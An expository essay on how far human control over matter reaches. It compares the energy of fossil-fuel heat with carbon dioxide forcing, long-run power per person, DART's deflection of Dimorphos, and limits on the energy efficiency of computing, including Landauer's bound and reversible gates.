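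*Relative importance of thermal versus carbon dioxide induced warming from fossil-fuel combustion* (Zhang and Caldeira, 2015) compares the two sources of warming in three cases: a single burst of burning, a power plant that burns fuel continuously, and the world's actual history of emissions. Zhang and Caldeira calculated the direct heat from each fuel's energy content and the amount of carbon dioxide from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's standard emission factors. They then calculated the forcing over time with a simple climate model designed to mimic a set of much larger ones.

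According to their journal paper, *Time scales and ratios of climate forcing* (2015), the gas from a given amount of fuel eventually traps more than 100,000 times as much energy as the fuel released when it burned. The gas overtakes the fire early. The American Geophysical Union's *Greenhouse gas-caused warming felt in just months* (2015) gives the times for each fuel:

| Fuel | Single burning: total energy trapped exceeds total heat released | Steady power plant: rate of trapping exceeds rate of heat release |
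|---|---|---|
| Coal | 34 days | 95 days |
| Oil | 45 days | 124 days |
| Natural gas | 59 days | 161 days |

Coal comes first because it releases the most carbon dioxide for each unit of heat. The times in the two columns differ, presumably because the researchers modelled the two cases differently, since the times would be the same if every tonne of gas trapped energy at a constant rate over the first few months. The difference doesn't affect the main result, because both sets of times are very short compared with the thousands of years that some of the gas stays in the air. That persistence also accounts for most of the factor of 100,000, which therefore depends heavily on how slowly the last of the gas disappears. Even using the 95-day figure, the carbon dioxide from coal would have to keep trapping energy at its initial rate for about 26,000 years to reach that factor.

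The present-day ratio is much smaller. Zhang and Caldeira found that the heat from current burning was about 1.71 per cent of the forcing from all the carbon dioxide that past burning had left in the air, so the gas was trapping about 58 times as much energy as the burning released. Most of that gas was only decades old and had nearly all of its effect still to come.

The trapped energy comes from the Sun. *Atmospheric carbon dioxide concentration as fuel gauge* gives the sunlight absorbed by the Earth as 238 watts per square metre, averaged over the whole surface. The total is 1.2 × 10^17 watts, more than 6,000 times humanity's power use. The forcing from fossil carbon dioxide is roughly 2 watts per square metre, less than one per cent of the absorbed sunlight. Physically, this resembles sailing, because a small change to a natural flow redirects far more energy than the agent spends.

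The warming caused by burning coal was not control, because no government or company chose a temperature for the planet and burned the fuel needed to reach it. People burned coal to run mills and power stations, and the carbon dioxide was waste, as oxygen was for the first microbes that released it. Nobody could have adjusted the effect quickly either, because the warming from an emission takes about ten years to peak (Ricke and Caldeira, 2014, *Maximum warming occurs about one decade after a carbon dioxide emission*). The factor of 100,000 is also not strictly a gain, because a gain is the output divided by the input signal, and here there was no signal.

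Control requires a chosen state and some means of reaching it, and knowing about a side effect provides neither. A driver who knows that the car's exhaust will drift somewhere does not control where it goes. Similarly, people have known about the warming for decades and have gone on burning fuel. This makes them more responsible for the warming, and arguably means it is no longer an accident, but it does not mean they control it.

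### When climate intervention would count as control

The most widely discussed form of deliberate climate intervention would use aircraft to spread reflective particles in the stratosphere, the layer of air above most weather. Offsetting a forcing of 2 watts per square metre would require reflecting a little under one per cent of the sunlight the Earth now absorbs. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines had a similar but uncontrolled effect when it put sulphur into the stratosphere and cooled the planet by about half a degree Celsius for a year or so.

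Replacing the volcano with aircraft would make the cooling deliberate, but not necessarily controlled. Somebody who releases particles to cool the planet "somewhat" has not chosen how much to cool it. To count as control, the plan would have to specify a property, a value and a tolerance, such as a global average temperature within 0.2 degrees of a stated figure. Success would mean control of that average only, and rainfall in India or the extent of Arctic ice might still change in ways that nobody had chosen.

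The people in charge would also need to know how much material to release, and climate models do not agree closely on this. To cancel the warming from a quadrupling of carbon dioxide, researchers had to dim the Sun by about 3 per cent in some models and about 5 per cent in others. An agent who followed the wrong model could miss the target by a wide margin. Measuring the temperature and adjusting the dose would help, although the climate responds slowly and varies by itself from year to year.

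Finally, the agent would have to hold the temperature at the target. The particles fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two, so the aircraft would have to keep replacing them for as long as the carbon dioxide continued to trap heat. If the flights stopped, most of the suppressed warming would return within a decade or two. The particles would reflect far more energy than the aircraft used as fuel, but the agent would control the temperature only as long as somebody kept supplying the fuel, particles and crews.

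## How far human control over matter has reached

A government that kept a fleet of such aircraft flying would draw on a power supply that people have built up over thousands of years. Gurses estimates this supply from the first writing, around 3200 BCE, to the present, and includes food for people and feed for their animals because muscles powered most control operations before 1950.

### Five thousand years of power

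Dividing the total by population separates population growth from growth in power per person. The populations below are rounded historical estimates, and the last column assumes that a resting body uses 100 watts.

| Year | Total power (watts) | Population | Watts per person | Multiple of a resting body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3200 BCE | 1.1 × 10^10 | 40 million | 280 | 3 |
| 1 CE | 8.8 × 10^10 | 230 million | 380 | 4 |
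| 1795 | 6.0 × 10^11 | 950 million | 630 | 6 |
| 1900 | 1.6 × 10^12 | 1.65 billion | 970 | 10 |
| 1950 | 3.5 × 10^12 | 2.5 billion | 1,400 | 14 |
| 2025 | 2.1 × 10^13 | 8.2 billion | 2,600 | 26 |

Total power has grown about 1,900-fold since 3200 BCE. The population has grown about 200-fold and average power per person about ninefold, so population accounts for most of the growth. Excluding food and feed, average power per person in 2025 is 23 times a resting body's power, the same multiple Gray calculated for 2015.

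Power per person only slightly more than doubled in the five thousand years before 1795, then quadrupled in the next 230 years.

The early figures are rough. Gurses's bounds for 3200 BCE range from 3 to 16 billion watts, and historians' estimates of the population differ severalfold. The two errors are linked, because 3 billion watts would not have fed 40 million people, so a low figure for power requires a low population. By 1900 the bounds narrow to between 1.4 and 1.9 trillion watts. The 1950 total includes wood and other traditional fuels but the 2025 total does not, so the table slightly understates growth since 1950.

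The power of the largest single machines has grown far more than average power per person. A labourer can keep up about 75 watts of useful work through a day, an ox perhaps 300 and a strong horse 700. A Roman waterwheel might have delivered 2,000 watts. People had long burned wood for cooking, warmth, and working clay and metal, but they could not turn much of the heat into motion until the steam engine. Around 1800 the largest of James Watt's engines delivered about 100,000 watts. The largest steam turbines in today's power stations deliver about 1.7 billion, more than 20 million times a labourer's output. A few operators can run such a turbine, but they direct so much power only because many other people use it. Its output equals the average share of about 660,000 people.

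The Great Pyramid of Giza shows how much people could do with muscle alone. Gurses estimates that each block took 2.8 × 10^8 joules, which a labourer whose body uses 500 watts would use in about 16 ten-hour days. The pyramid's 2.3 million or so blocks therefore took about 6 × 10^14 joules, an amount humanity now uses in half a minute.

### Rock moved and things made

The geologist Roger Hooke estimated in *On the history of humans as geomorphic agents* (2000) that people deliberately moved about 6 tonnes of earth per person per year, or roughly 35 billion tonnes in all. He took figures for mining, road-building and house-building in the United States, where the total was about 30 tonnes per person, and scaled them to the rest of the world. He also estimated that all the earth people had moved in 5,000 years would make a mountain range 4,000 metres high, 40 kilometres wide and 100 kilometres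 long.

A later estimate is much higher. In *Humans are the most significant global geomorphological driving force of the 21st century* (2018), Anthony Cooper and colleagues at the British Geological Survey started from world mineral production and added estimates for waste rock and construction. Their total for 2015 was about 300 billion tonnes, roughly 24 times the sediment that the world's major rivers carry to the sea. Mining had grown since Hooke wrote, but hardly ninefold, so most of the difference must come from what each study counted. The amount of earth people move is therefore known only to within a factor of several.

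Moving either amount takes little energy. Raising 300 billion tonnes by 100 metres every year takes at least 9 billion watts, less than 0.05% of the power humanity uses. Real excavators and trucks use far more than this minimum, but people still use most of their energy for other things, such as heating, transport and making materials.

In *Global human-made mass exceeds all living biomass* (2020), Emily Elhacham and colleagues at the Weizmann Institute of Science in Israel estimated the mass of all human-made objects still in use. They counted concrete, gravel, brick, asphalt, metal and other materials, but not waste or earth that people had merely moved. The total was about 1.1 trillion tonnes and was doubling roughly every 20 years. The dry mass of all living things was also about 1.1 trillion tonnes, and they concluded that human-made mass overtook it in 2020, give or take six years.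 Including the water in living things moves the crossing to about 2037. The date depends mainly on the estimate for plants, which make up most living mass and are hard to weigh.

Human-made objects now amount to about 140 tonnes per person, or 2,000 times the mass of a human body. In 1900, according to Elhacham and colleagues, their total mass was only 3 per cent of the mass of all living things. It has since grown about 30-fold, while humanity's power use has grown 13-fold.

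*Scale and diversity of the physical technosphere* (2017), by the geologist Jan Zalasiewicz and colleagues, estimated a total of 30 trillion tonnes, 27 times as large as the 1.1 trillion tonnes of human-made objects. The word "technosphere", coined by Peter Haff, one of the colleagues, means the system of all human technology together with the people in it. The team multiplied the area of each kind of altered land by an assumed depth and density. Cities, for example, covered 3.7 million square kilometres, and a layer 2 metres deep at 1.5 tonnes per cubic metre gives 11 trillion tonnes. But the total also includes ploughed soil, pasture and 2 trillion tonnes of seabed scraped by fishing trawlers. Trawler crews don't choose the shape of the seabed the way a builder chooses where the concrete in a wall will go. The 30 trillion tonnes therefore mostly measure influence, and the 1.1 trillion tonnes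 are a better guide to control, though some of those objects are crumbling or badly made.

### The Moon

Between 1969 and 1972 NASA's Apollo programme landed twelve people on the Moon, 384,000 kilometres away. They chose stones by hand, set up instruments and brought back 382 kilograms of rock and soil. Each of the six landings required a rocket of about 2,900 tonnes, mostly propellant, or about 46 tonnes of rocket for each kilogram brought back.

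The Apollo astronauts could control matter on the Moon very precisely, but only in small amounts. A small excavator could lift all 382 kilograms of the samples they collected in a scoop or two. The lander's batteries supplied roughly 2,000 watts, about as much as an electric kettle uses, and the rocket's much greater power was available only during the journey.

### The impact on Dimorphos

People have moved much larger masses in space by crashing spacecraft into them. NASA's DART, a spacecraft of about 570 kilograms, hit Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 metres across that orbits a larger one called Didymos. According to *Ejecta fate and deposition in the Didymos-Dimorphos system after the DART impact* (2026), it struck on 26 September 2022 at 6.1449 kilometres per second. The two asteroids were then about 11 million kilometres from Earth.

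*The Dynamical State of the Didymos System* (Richardson, Agrusa and colleagues, 2025) reports that Dimorphos's orbital period around Didymos fell by 33 minutes, from 11.92 hours to 11.37. The first estimate of the change in Dimorphos's orbital speed was 2.7 millimetres per second, or about 10 metres an hour. Estimates from later models were slightly lower, partly because the impact also changed the asteroid's shape.

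The spacecraft's own momentum explains only part of this change. The collision threw rock back into space, and the recoil pushed Dimorphos further in the direction DART had been travelling. Researchers express the combined effect as a momentum factor, the total momentum given to the asteroid divided by the momentum the spacecraft brought. Ignoring the exact angle of the collision:

momentum factor ≈ (mass of Dimorphos × change in its speed) / (mass of DART × speed of DART).

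The denominator is 570 × 6,145, or 3.5 million kilogram-metres per second. Astronomers measured the change in speed from Earth, but they had not directly measured the asteroid's mass. At a density of 2,400 kilograms per cubic metre, an asteroid of this size has a mass of 4.2 billion kilograms, which gives a factor of about 3.3. The first published value, 3.61, was based on the same density and also accounted for the angle. Richardson and colleagues note that the factor could be anywhere from 2.2 to 4.9 across the range of plausible densities.

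Two studies from 2026 point to the bottom of that range. *Direct detection of an asteroid's heliocentric deflection* (2026) used radar and stellar occultations, in which an asteroid briefly blocks the light of a star, to measure how much the impact changed the pair's path around the Sun. The impact slowed the pair by 11.7 ± 1.3 micrometres per second, which implies a momentum factor of about 2.0 for the whole system and a density of about 1,540 kilograms per cubic metre for Dimorphos. This was the first measurement of a human-caused change in a celestial body's orbit around the Sun. According to NASA, the impact changed the pair's 2.1-year orbital period by 0.15 seconds.

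Song, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DART ejecta reveal the recoil momentum budget of a kinetic impact*, instead adjusted a simulation of the debris until it matched photographs from the Hubble Space Telescope and from LICIACube, a small Italian craft that flew past just after the impact. From the total momentum of the simulated debris, they calculated a factor of 2.13 ± 0.19 without assuming a mass for Dimorphos. Combined with the measured change in orbit, this factor implies a density of about 1,435 kilograms per cubic metre and a mass of about 2.5 billion kilograms, 4.5 million times that of the spacecraft. Because the two methods rely on largely different observations, their agreement makes a factor near 2 much more likely than the original 3.61.

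Song and colleagues also found that the most visible debris was a poor guide to the recoil. In their representative simulation, particles with radii under 3 centimetres accounted for 96 per cent of the area that scattered sunlight but only 59 per cent of the recoil. Debris moving faster than 1 metre per second made up 4 per cent of the ejected mass but supplied 71 per cent of the recoil.

A factor of 2 means that the debris doubled the spacecraft's push, but the result is still small. A change of 2.7 millimetres per second would move a lone asteroid about 85 kilometres from its old path each year, and by the Earth's radius in 75 years. The pair together, at 11.7 micrometres per second, drifts only about 370 metres a year. These figures ignore the Sun's gravity, which would roughly triple the drift along an orbit.

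NASA chose the target, the time and the direction of the push. It required the orbital period to change by at least 73 seconds, and the actual change was 27 times that. Before the impact, researchers had predicted only that the momentum factor would lie between 1 and 5. The team therefore controlled whether the orbit would shorten by some minimum amount, but not by how much. That might be enough to protect the Earth from an asteroid, as long as a larger push could not send it onto a more dangerous path.

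### What Hera found

The European Space Agency's Hera spacecraft launched in October 2024 and reached the pair in November 2026. It photographed the crater on 3 November from an average distance of 31.6 kilometres, at about three metres per pixel, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *ESA's Hera spacecraft captures images of asteroid impact crater* (2026).

The first pictures made the unplanned effects much clearer. The Russian-language report *Зонд Hera приблизлся к астероиду Диморф и показал новые детальные снимки* (2026) describes a stadium-sized crater that spans the full width of Dimorphos. One side of the asteroid is flattened, and it now rotates chaotically. Hundreds of previously unknown boulders, each several metres across, orbit the asteroid pair, and Hera's operators have to allow for them when they bring the craft closer. Elsewhere on Dimorphos, the boulder fields look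 much as they did before.

Researchers had expected some of this. Richardson and colleagues thought the asteroid might be tumbling, and *High-Speed Boulders and the Debris Field in DART Ejecta* (2025) calculated that flying boulders could have tilted its orbit by about 0.85 degrees, although their momentum was uncertain by a factor of two or three. Early measurements found no change in the rotation period of the larger asteroid, Didymos, to within a second or so, but *A change of the rotation period of asteroid (65803) Didymos* (2026) improves the earlier estimate of that period almost a thousandfold and attributes a change to the impact.

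Hera has not yet measured the mass of Dimorphos. That measurement will test both 2026 estimates of the momentum factor. ESA plans to bring the spacecraft within 13 kilometres in December and to release two small satellites in January 2027, one with a radar that can probe the asteroid's interior.

### Voyager 1

Voyager 1, which NASA launched in September 1977, is the most distant machine that people can still command. On 18 November 2026 it became the first human-made object to reach one light-day from Earth, the distance light travels in 24 hours. NASA puts that distance at 25.9 billion kilometres, according to The Vanguard USA's *Voyager 1 Set to Reach One Light-Day From Earth on Nov. 18* (2026).

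Engineers can still choose which of Voyager 1's systems to run and which way the craft points, but they cannot reverse its course or steer it to another star. The Watchers' *Right about now, Voyager 1 is crossing a line* (2026) gives its transmitter power as 23 watts and its data rate as about 160 bits per second. If the craft's dish concentrates the beam about 60,000-fold, a 70-metre antenna on Earth collects around 6 × 10^-19 watts of the signal at the craft's present distance. Its plutonium generator loses about 4 watts of output each year, so engineers have switched off heaters, cameras and all but two of the scientific instruments.

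Even this control is fragile. IBTimes UK's *NASA's Voyager 1 Hits Historic One Light-Day Milestone* reports that on 14 November, four days before the milestone, NASA's team learned that the probe had stopped returning data. Its plain radio signal still arrives, so the transmitter works and the antenna still points at Earth. NASA suspects a fault in the computer that gathers and formats the data, and expects that finding the cause could take weeks or longer.

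Voyager 1 sets a new distance record every second without any improvement in technology. It coasts at about 17 kilometres per second, a speed it gained largely from its flybys of Jupiter and Saturn. As its onboard power declines, its operators have less control over it.

### Control and observation at a distance

A few cases at different distances give a rough test of whether people's ability to control matter declines faster with distance than their ability to observe it. The figures for the space station, the landers and onboard power are approximate.

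| Case | Distance from Earth's surface (km) | Mass directed | Power on site (watts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human activity on Earth | 0 | At least 35 billion tonnes of earth a year | 2 × 10^13 |
| International Space Station | 400 | 420 tonnes | 100,000 |
| Apollo lander on the Moon | 384,000 | 15 tonnes | 2,000 |
| DART at Dimorphos | 11 million | 2.5 million tonnes, slowed by 2.7 mm/s | A few thousand |
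| Perseverance rover on Mars | 55 to 400 million | 1 tonne | 110 |
| Voyager 1 | 25.9 billion | 0.7 tonnes | About 200 |

Available power falls by far the most steeply in the first 400 kilometres above the Earth, by a factor of 200 million. Between the space station and Voyager 1, distance grows 65-million-fold, but power falls only about 500-fold and mass about 600-fold. This suggests that the main obstacle so far has been lifting equipment off the Earth rather than distance.

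DART is an exception to the pattern because its operators needed to change only Dimorphos's orbit, very slightly, and nothing resisted the change except the asteroid's own mass. The same spacecraft could not have done construction work there, such as building a wall.

People control nothing beyond Voyager 1, although astronomers observe galaxies whose light has travelled for more than 13 billion years, nearly 5 trillion times as long as a signal takes to reach the spacecraft. Radio broadcasts have travelled about 100 light years, but they can only influence, not control, anything they reach.

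Observation reaches much farther than control because the distant object supplies the light. An astronomer needs equipment only at the receiving end. Someone who wants to move a distant rock must get energy to it, and so far has also had to send equipment, except when a machine already there could take commands by radio. Observation loses detail with distance, however. Telescopes on Earth could time the orbit of Dimorphos to within seconds but could not show the crater, so ESA had to send a spacecraft.

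These cases support the claim that control falls off much faster with distance than observation does. They don't give a formula for how fast, because engineers chose each craft's mass and power to suit its task and budget, and nobody has tried to send as much equipment as possible to each distance.

### Extending the trend

Past growth is a poor basis for predicting how much power people will direct. Between 3200 BCE and 1 CE, the power people directed grew by about 0.065 per cent a year. Extending that rate to 2025 gives 3.3 × 10^11 watts, about a sixtieth of the true figure, because coal, oil and gas made growth faster. A forecast based on the rapid growth since 1900 could be too high by just as large a factor.

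Population may stop growing, which is one reason to expect a change. Since 1950 total power has risen by about 2.4 per cent a year, of which population contributed about 1.6 points and power per person 0.8. The United Nations expects the world's population to peak in the 2080s at a little over 10 billion. After that, power per person would have to grow three times as fast as it has since 1950 to maintain the same total growth. The historical figures do not rule this out, but they include no long period in which it happened.

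The space missions are even harder to generalise from. In Physics World's *Debris ejected from the DART impact*, the researcher Cristina Thomas cautions that DART "is just one data point" and that other asteroids could have different properties. Many asteroids are probably piles of rubble like Dimorphos, so the result should be useful for some of them. A solid metal asteroid might throw out much less debris, in which case the same impact would transfer little more than the spacecraft's own momentum.

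## How much capability has grown through efficiency instead of size

Even if power per person stopped growing, people could still do more by using less energy for each task. In the September 2026 preprint that proposed the control operation, Gurses also estimates how much of humanity's past growth in capability came from efficiency and how much from power.

### Operations per second

Suppose a civilization has N devices, each device performs f control operations per second, and each operation takes ε joules. Together the devices use N × f × ε watts, which cannot exceed the civilization's total power P. The most operations it can perform per second is therefore

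Ω = P / ε.

A civilization's total computing rate depends on its power and the energy each operation uses, not on how many devices it has or how fast each one runs. With 100 watts and 2 joules per operation, it can perform 50 operations per second, on either one fast device or fifty slow ones.

The formula also splits growth in Ω into a part from power and a part from efficiency. If power rises tenfold and the energy per operation falls to a hundredth of what it was, Ω rises a thousandfold, which is three factors of ten. Power accounts for one of them and efficiency for two, so efficiency's share of the growth is two thirds. All of Gurses's percentages are shares of this kind.

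By the definition of a control operation, a logic gate that overwrites its output performs one. For larger calculations, Gurses counts each bit of the result, so adding two ten-digit numbers takes 33 operations and a calculation with a 64-bit result takes 64. This undercounts the operations, because a processor flips many switches for each bit of its answer. The energy includes the fuel that power stations burn, about 3.5 joules for each joule of electricity delivered in 1950 and 2.3 in 2025.

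Ω is the rate people would reach if they used all their power for one kind of operation, so it measures capacity rather than actual use. Data centres used an average of 55 billion watts of electricity in 2025. Counting the fuel used to generate it, that was 0.7 per cent of humanity's energy supply.

### ENIAC and El Capitan

ENIAC, announced in 1946, was the first general-purpose electronic computer. El Capitan, in California, was the fastest machine on the TOP500 list of supercomputers through 2025, until a Chinese system called LineShine displaced it in the TOP500 (2026) list of June. Gurses's figures for the two machines are:

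| | ENIAC | El Capitan |
|---|---|---|
| Electric power (watts) | 150,000 | 29.7 million |
| Calculations per second | 5,000 | 1.81 × 10^18 |
| Bits in each result | 33 | 64 |
| Control operations per second | 1.7 × 10^5 | 1.2 × 10^20 |
| Electricity per operation (joules) | 0.9 | 2.6 × 10^-13 |
| Fuel and other primary energy per operation (joules) | 3.2 | 5.9 × 10^-13 |

The energy per operation fell by a factor of 5 × 10^12, or 12.7 powers of ten. Between 1950 and 2025 humanity's power use rose sixfold, or 0.8 powers of ten. Efficiency therefore accounts for 12.7 of the 13.5 powers of ten by which humanity's computing capacity grew, or 94 per cent. insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) gives El Capitan's efficiency as 60.9 billion calculations per second per watt, which leads to the same 2.6 × 10^-13 joules.

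Efficiency gains since 1950 would let people compute about five trillion times as fast using the same power. Computing capability has therefore grown without a matching growth in energy use.

The machines themselves did grow, with El Capitan drawing about 200 times as much electricity as ENIAC did. Comparing only these two machines lowers efficiency's share to 86 per cent. Gurses also leaves out the energy and material needed to build the machines, so the comparison does not measure the support base behind them.

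The energy efficiency of calculation barely improved for most of history. According to Gurses, an operation took 12 joules on an abacus (at the speed of a 1946 champion), 3.8 on a mechanical calculator of 1856 and 2.2 on the Comptometer, a desk machine with keys, in 1913. ENIAC, at 3.2 joules, was less efficient than the Comptometer. It was much faster, but it used correspondingly more power. Until 1946, humanity's capacity to calculate grew mainly because more power went into calculating, and the enormous gains in efficiency have all come in the last eighty years.

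### Storage, transfer and construction

Gurses makes the same split for storing information, sending it, and construction, which means building specified details into a product. For processing, storage and transfer, Gurses starts from the first documented cost, and for construction from the Jacquard loom of 1804:

| Kind of operation | Early cost (joules) | Cost in 2025 (joules) | Efficiency's share of growth |
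|---|---|---|---|
| Processing | 3.8 (mechanical calculator, 1856) | 2 × 10^-15 (addition on a chip) | 92% |
| Storage | 29 (scribe, 793) | 10^-9 (solid-state drive) | 82% |
| Transfer | 1,700 (optical telegraph, 1795) | 5 × 10^-11 (fibre-optic module) | 90% |
| Construction, per bit | 0.61 (Jacquard loom, 1804) | 10^-18 (ribosome) | 92% |
| Construction, per transistor | 0.61 (Jacquard loom, 1804) | 1.7 × 10^-3 (chip factory) | 63% |

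The Jacquard loom used punched cards to set each thread of a pattern. Gurses had to use the speed of a 1910 loom in place of its own, so the starting cost for construction is a rough estimate.

The two figures for construction differ so much because one describes protein assembly in bacteria and the other describes chip manufacturing. Since the late 1970s people have inserted designed genes into bacteria, whose ribosomes then assemble the chosen protein using very little energy per bit. But nobody can direct ribosomes to build a bridge or a turbine, so a chip factory is a better example of an industry. Using the chip factory figure, the energy needed per operation has fallen only about 360-fold since 1804, while humanity's power use has risen 30-fold.

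The 63 per cent is probably too low for chips, because Gurses counts each transistor as one operation, although many bits of information determine its shape and position. Between 1993 and 2025, the energy chip factories used per transistor fell about 5,000-fold, although a factory's power use rose roughly tenfold. The share for construction in general is unknown, because most of what people build is neither protein nor chips.

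### The thermal floor

Erasing a bit must release at least a certain amount of heat. To derive this minimum, we can imagine a box that contains one molecule of gas, with the left and right halves of the box representing the two values of a bit. Nobody knows which half the molecule is in. Pushing a piston in from the right until only the left half of the box remains sets the bit to "left", whatever it was before.

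The molecule keeps bouncing off the piston, so pushing takes work. One molecule in a volume V exerts an average pressure of kT/V, where T is the temperature above absolute zero and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per degree. If the box starts with volume V₀ and the piston moves slowly, the work is

∫ (kT/V) dV, from V₀/2 to V₀, which equals kT ln 2.

At a constant temperature the molecule's average energy does not change, so all of this work leaves the box as heat. At 300 kelvin (27 °C), that heat is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules.

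The result holds for any device. The operation takes the bit from two equally likely states to one, which lowers its entropy by k ln 2. The second law of thermodynamics requires the surroundings to gain at least as much entropy, so they must absorb at least kT ln 2 of heat. The physicist Rolf Landauer published this limit in 1961. Experimenters have since come close to it by slowly moving a microscopic bead into one of two traps, chosen in advance.

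Gurses uses a figure of 6.5 × 10^-16 joules each time a modern logic gate switches, or 1.5 × 10^-15 joules counting the fuel used to generate the electricity. The larger figure is about 500,000 times the theoretical minimum at 300 kelvin. The chip industry's roadmap projects that the energy per switch will only halve by 2033.

Part of the gap comes from the need for reliability. Random thermal motion can flip a switch unless an energy barrier holds it in place, and ordinary gates discard the barrier's energy each time they switch. A barrier about 100 times the thermal floor would let a very fast switch run for the age of the universe without a thermal error. Gates could still improve about 5,000-fold before reaching that level. The level is not a strict limit, because a gate that switches slowly can be reliable without discarding the barrier's energy.

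Refrigerating a computer doesn't lower the minimum total energy needed to erase a bit. A bit erased at a low temperature releases less heat, but the refrigerator has to pump that heat into the warm room, and the extra work at least cancels the saving. The minimum depends on the temperature at which the heat finally leaves. A civilization that radiated its heat into space at close to the sky's temperature of 2.7 kelvin could lower the minimum by a factor of about 110, but it would need enormous radiators.

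### Why smaller objects do not lower the floor

Barrow thought that working at smaller scales takes less energy, and the history of computing seems to support this. But the theoretical minimum, kT ln 2, doesn't depend on length or mass. Putting a marble into one of two cups and putting an atom into one of two sites both reduce two possibilities to one, so both require the same minimum energy. In practice people use far more energy on the marble, so they have less room to improve when working with atoms.

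Shrinking has helped because it brought the energy real devices use closer to the physical minimum. Switching a gate takes roughly CV² of energy, where V is the voltage and C is the capacitance, the charge the gate needs per volt. Shrinking every dimension 500-fold, from 10 micrometres to 20 nanometres, also reduces C 500-fold. As devices shrank, the voltage fell from between 5 and 15 volts to 0.7 volts, which cut the energy by a further factor of 50 to 460.

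Together these changes account for a drop of 4.4 to 5.4 powers of ten in the energy of a switching event, out of a total drop of 11.7 since 1950. The rest came from replacing the vacuum tube with the early transistor, which made the device smaller but also changed how it worked. Gurses cannot separate those two effects.

Below a certain size, shrinking a switch increases the energy it uses. Confining a particle to a smaller space takes more energy because of quantum mechanics, and for an electron at room temperature this energy exceeds the thermal floor below about 1.5 nanometres. Confining an electron to the width of an atom takes about 6 × 10^-19 joules, about 200 times the floor, and an ordinary switch would lose that energy at every operation. Fixing an atom permanently in place avoids this repeated loss, because the confinement energy stays in the finished object.

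### The slowing trend

The best-known record of computing efficiency is Koomey's law. *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing* (Koomey, Berard and colleagues, 2011) found that computation per unit of electricity had doubled about every year and a half for more than six decades.

That pace had already ended by the time they published. Samuel Naffziger, an engineer at the chipmaker AMD, and Koomey later wrote in Electronic Design that the doubling time at full output had lengthened to about 2.6 years around 2000. That cut the gain per decade from about 100-fold to 16-fold. For laptops in everyday use, efficiency kept doubling about every 1.7 years until 2016, because designers learned to switch off idle parts. Naffziger and Koomey expected these gains to run out once idle parts used almost no power.

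The energy efficiency of supercomputers grew at the same slower pace, then nearly stopped growing. *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* reports that the best efficiency rose from 4.5 billion calculations per second per watt in late 2013 to 65.39 billion in 2023, or a doubling about every 2.6 years. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) put the record at 73.28 billion in June 2026, unchanged in six months and only 12 per cent higher than in 2023.

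The supercomputer test probably overstates the slowdown, because it uses 64-bit numbers and chipmakers have concentrated on the less precise arithmetic that AI needs. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that the efficiency of leading AI chips had doubled every two years. However, some of that gain comes from using fewer bits per number, which can't be reduced below one.

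Other researchers have asked how far the present kind of chip can go. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, considered chips made with CMOS, the technology in nearly all processors, and added up the energy lost in three places:

- *Switching.* A 4-bit calculation has to switch at least 30 transistors, and perhaps as many as 3,000 once the control circuits are included.
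- *Wires.* The chip must charge and discharge the wires that carry signals. The capacitance of a centimetre of wire hardly changes as chips shrink, so wires have come to dominate the energy bill.
- *Leakage.* Transistors lose a little current even when they are idle.

The central estimate of the ceiling is 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit calculations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of chips in 2023. Reaching it would take between seven and eight doublings. If chipmakers could keep doubling efficiency every 2.6 years, they would get there in the early 2040s, but sustaining that pace has already taken ever more research. The estimate could be off by a factor of ten or so, which would move the date by nearly nine years. Even at this ceiling, each bit of a result would take almost 20,000 times as much energy as the thermal floor.

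*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is more pessimistic. It puts the practical floor for CMOS at about 10^-13 joules per operation, citing Ho and colleagues among others. But the estimate by Ho and colleagues works out to about 2 × 10^-16 joules for a 4-bit calculation, which is 500 times lower. The two figures may refer to different kinds of operation, and the higher one should not be taken as a limit on all arithmetic.

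### Reversible computing

The thermal floor applies to erasing information, and a computer need not erase at every step. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. An output of 0 could come from any of three input pairs, so the gate loses information about its inputs. A reversible gate keeps enough information to recover them. One such gate takes two bits, A and B, leaves A unchanged and replaces B with a bit that records whether A and B differed. Applying the gate again restores B. The physicist Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer made of reversible gates could do any calculation, copy out the answer and then run backwards to clear its working, with no minimum heat per step.

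To benefit from reversible computing, engineers also have to stop wasting the energy in each switch. Connecting a capacitor suddenly to a fixed voltage wastes as much energy as the capacitor stores. Raising the voltage gradually wastes less, and the loss is roughly inversely proportional to the time taken. A circuit that runs ten times more slowly might therefore release a tenth of the heat per operation, but its owner would need ten times as many circuits to do the same work in the same time. Reversible computing therefore saves energy partly by using more equipment, and both count towards physical scale.

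Laboratory devices suggest that the savings could be large. Gurses reports that Takeuchi and colleagues measured about 10^-20 joules per gate and bit in slowly switched superconducting circuits near 4 kelvin. Large refrigeration plants use about 230 joules for each joule of heat they remove at that temperature, so the total energy use would be about 2 × 10^-18 joules, roughly 300 times less than that of an ordinary gate. A small refrigerator could use up to 10,000 joules for each joule removed, which would cancel nearly all of the advantage. A complete computer would also need memory and connections to the outside world, and nobody has shown that it would keep the whole saving.

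A computer built from reversible gates would still have to erase bits, which uses energy, to correct random errors and clear space for its answers. The basic steps of a quantum computer are reversible, but Gurses estimates that a projected machine of 20 million quantum bits would use about 3 × 10^-5 joules each time it reset one of them to check for errors. That is about 10^16 times the theoretical minimum for erasing a bit.

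Gurses does not count reversible steps as control operations. This makes sense for a measure of setting matter, but it means a reversible computer could become far more useful while its score hardly changed.

### More efficient computers, more electricity

More efficient computing has not reduced its total energy use. *Sustainable Computing* (2022) found that, even on the most optimistic estimates, decades of improvement had only kept that total nearly constant, because demand grew about as fast as efficiency.

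In AI, power use is now growing faster than efficiency. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the hardware becomes about 40 per cent more efficient each year, but that as of 2025 the power needed to train the largest models was doubling annually. If both rates apply to the same systems, the rate of computation grows 2.8-fold a year. Measured in powers of ten, efficiency supplies about a third of that growth and power the other two-thirds. Efficiency supplied 94 per cent of the growth from ENIAC to El Capitan, so its large share in the past was not a permanent feature of computing.

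### Lifting a load and making steel

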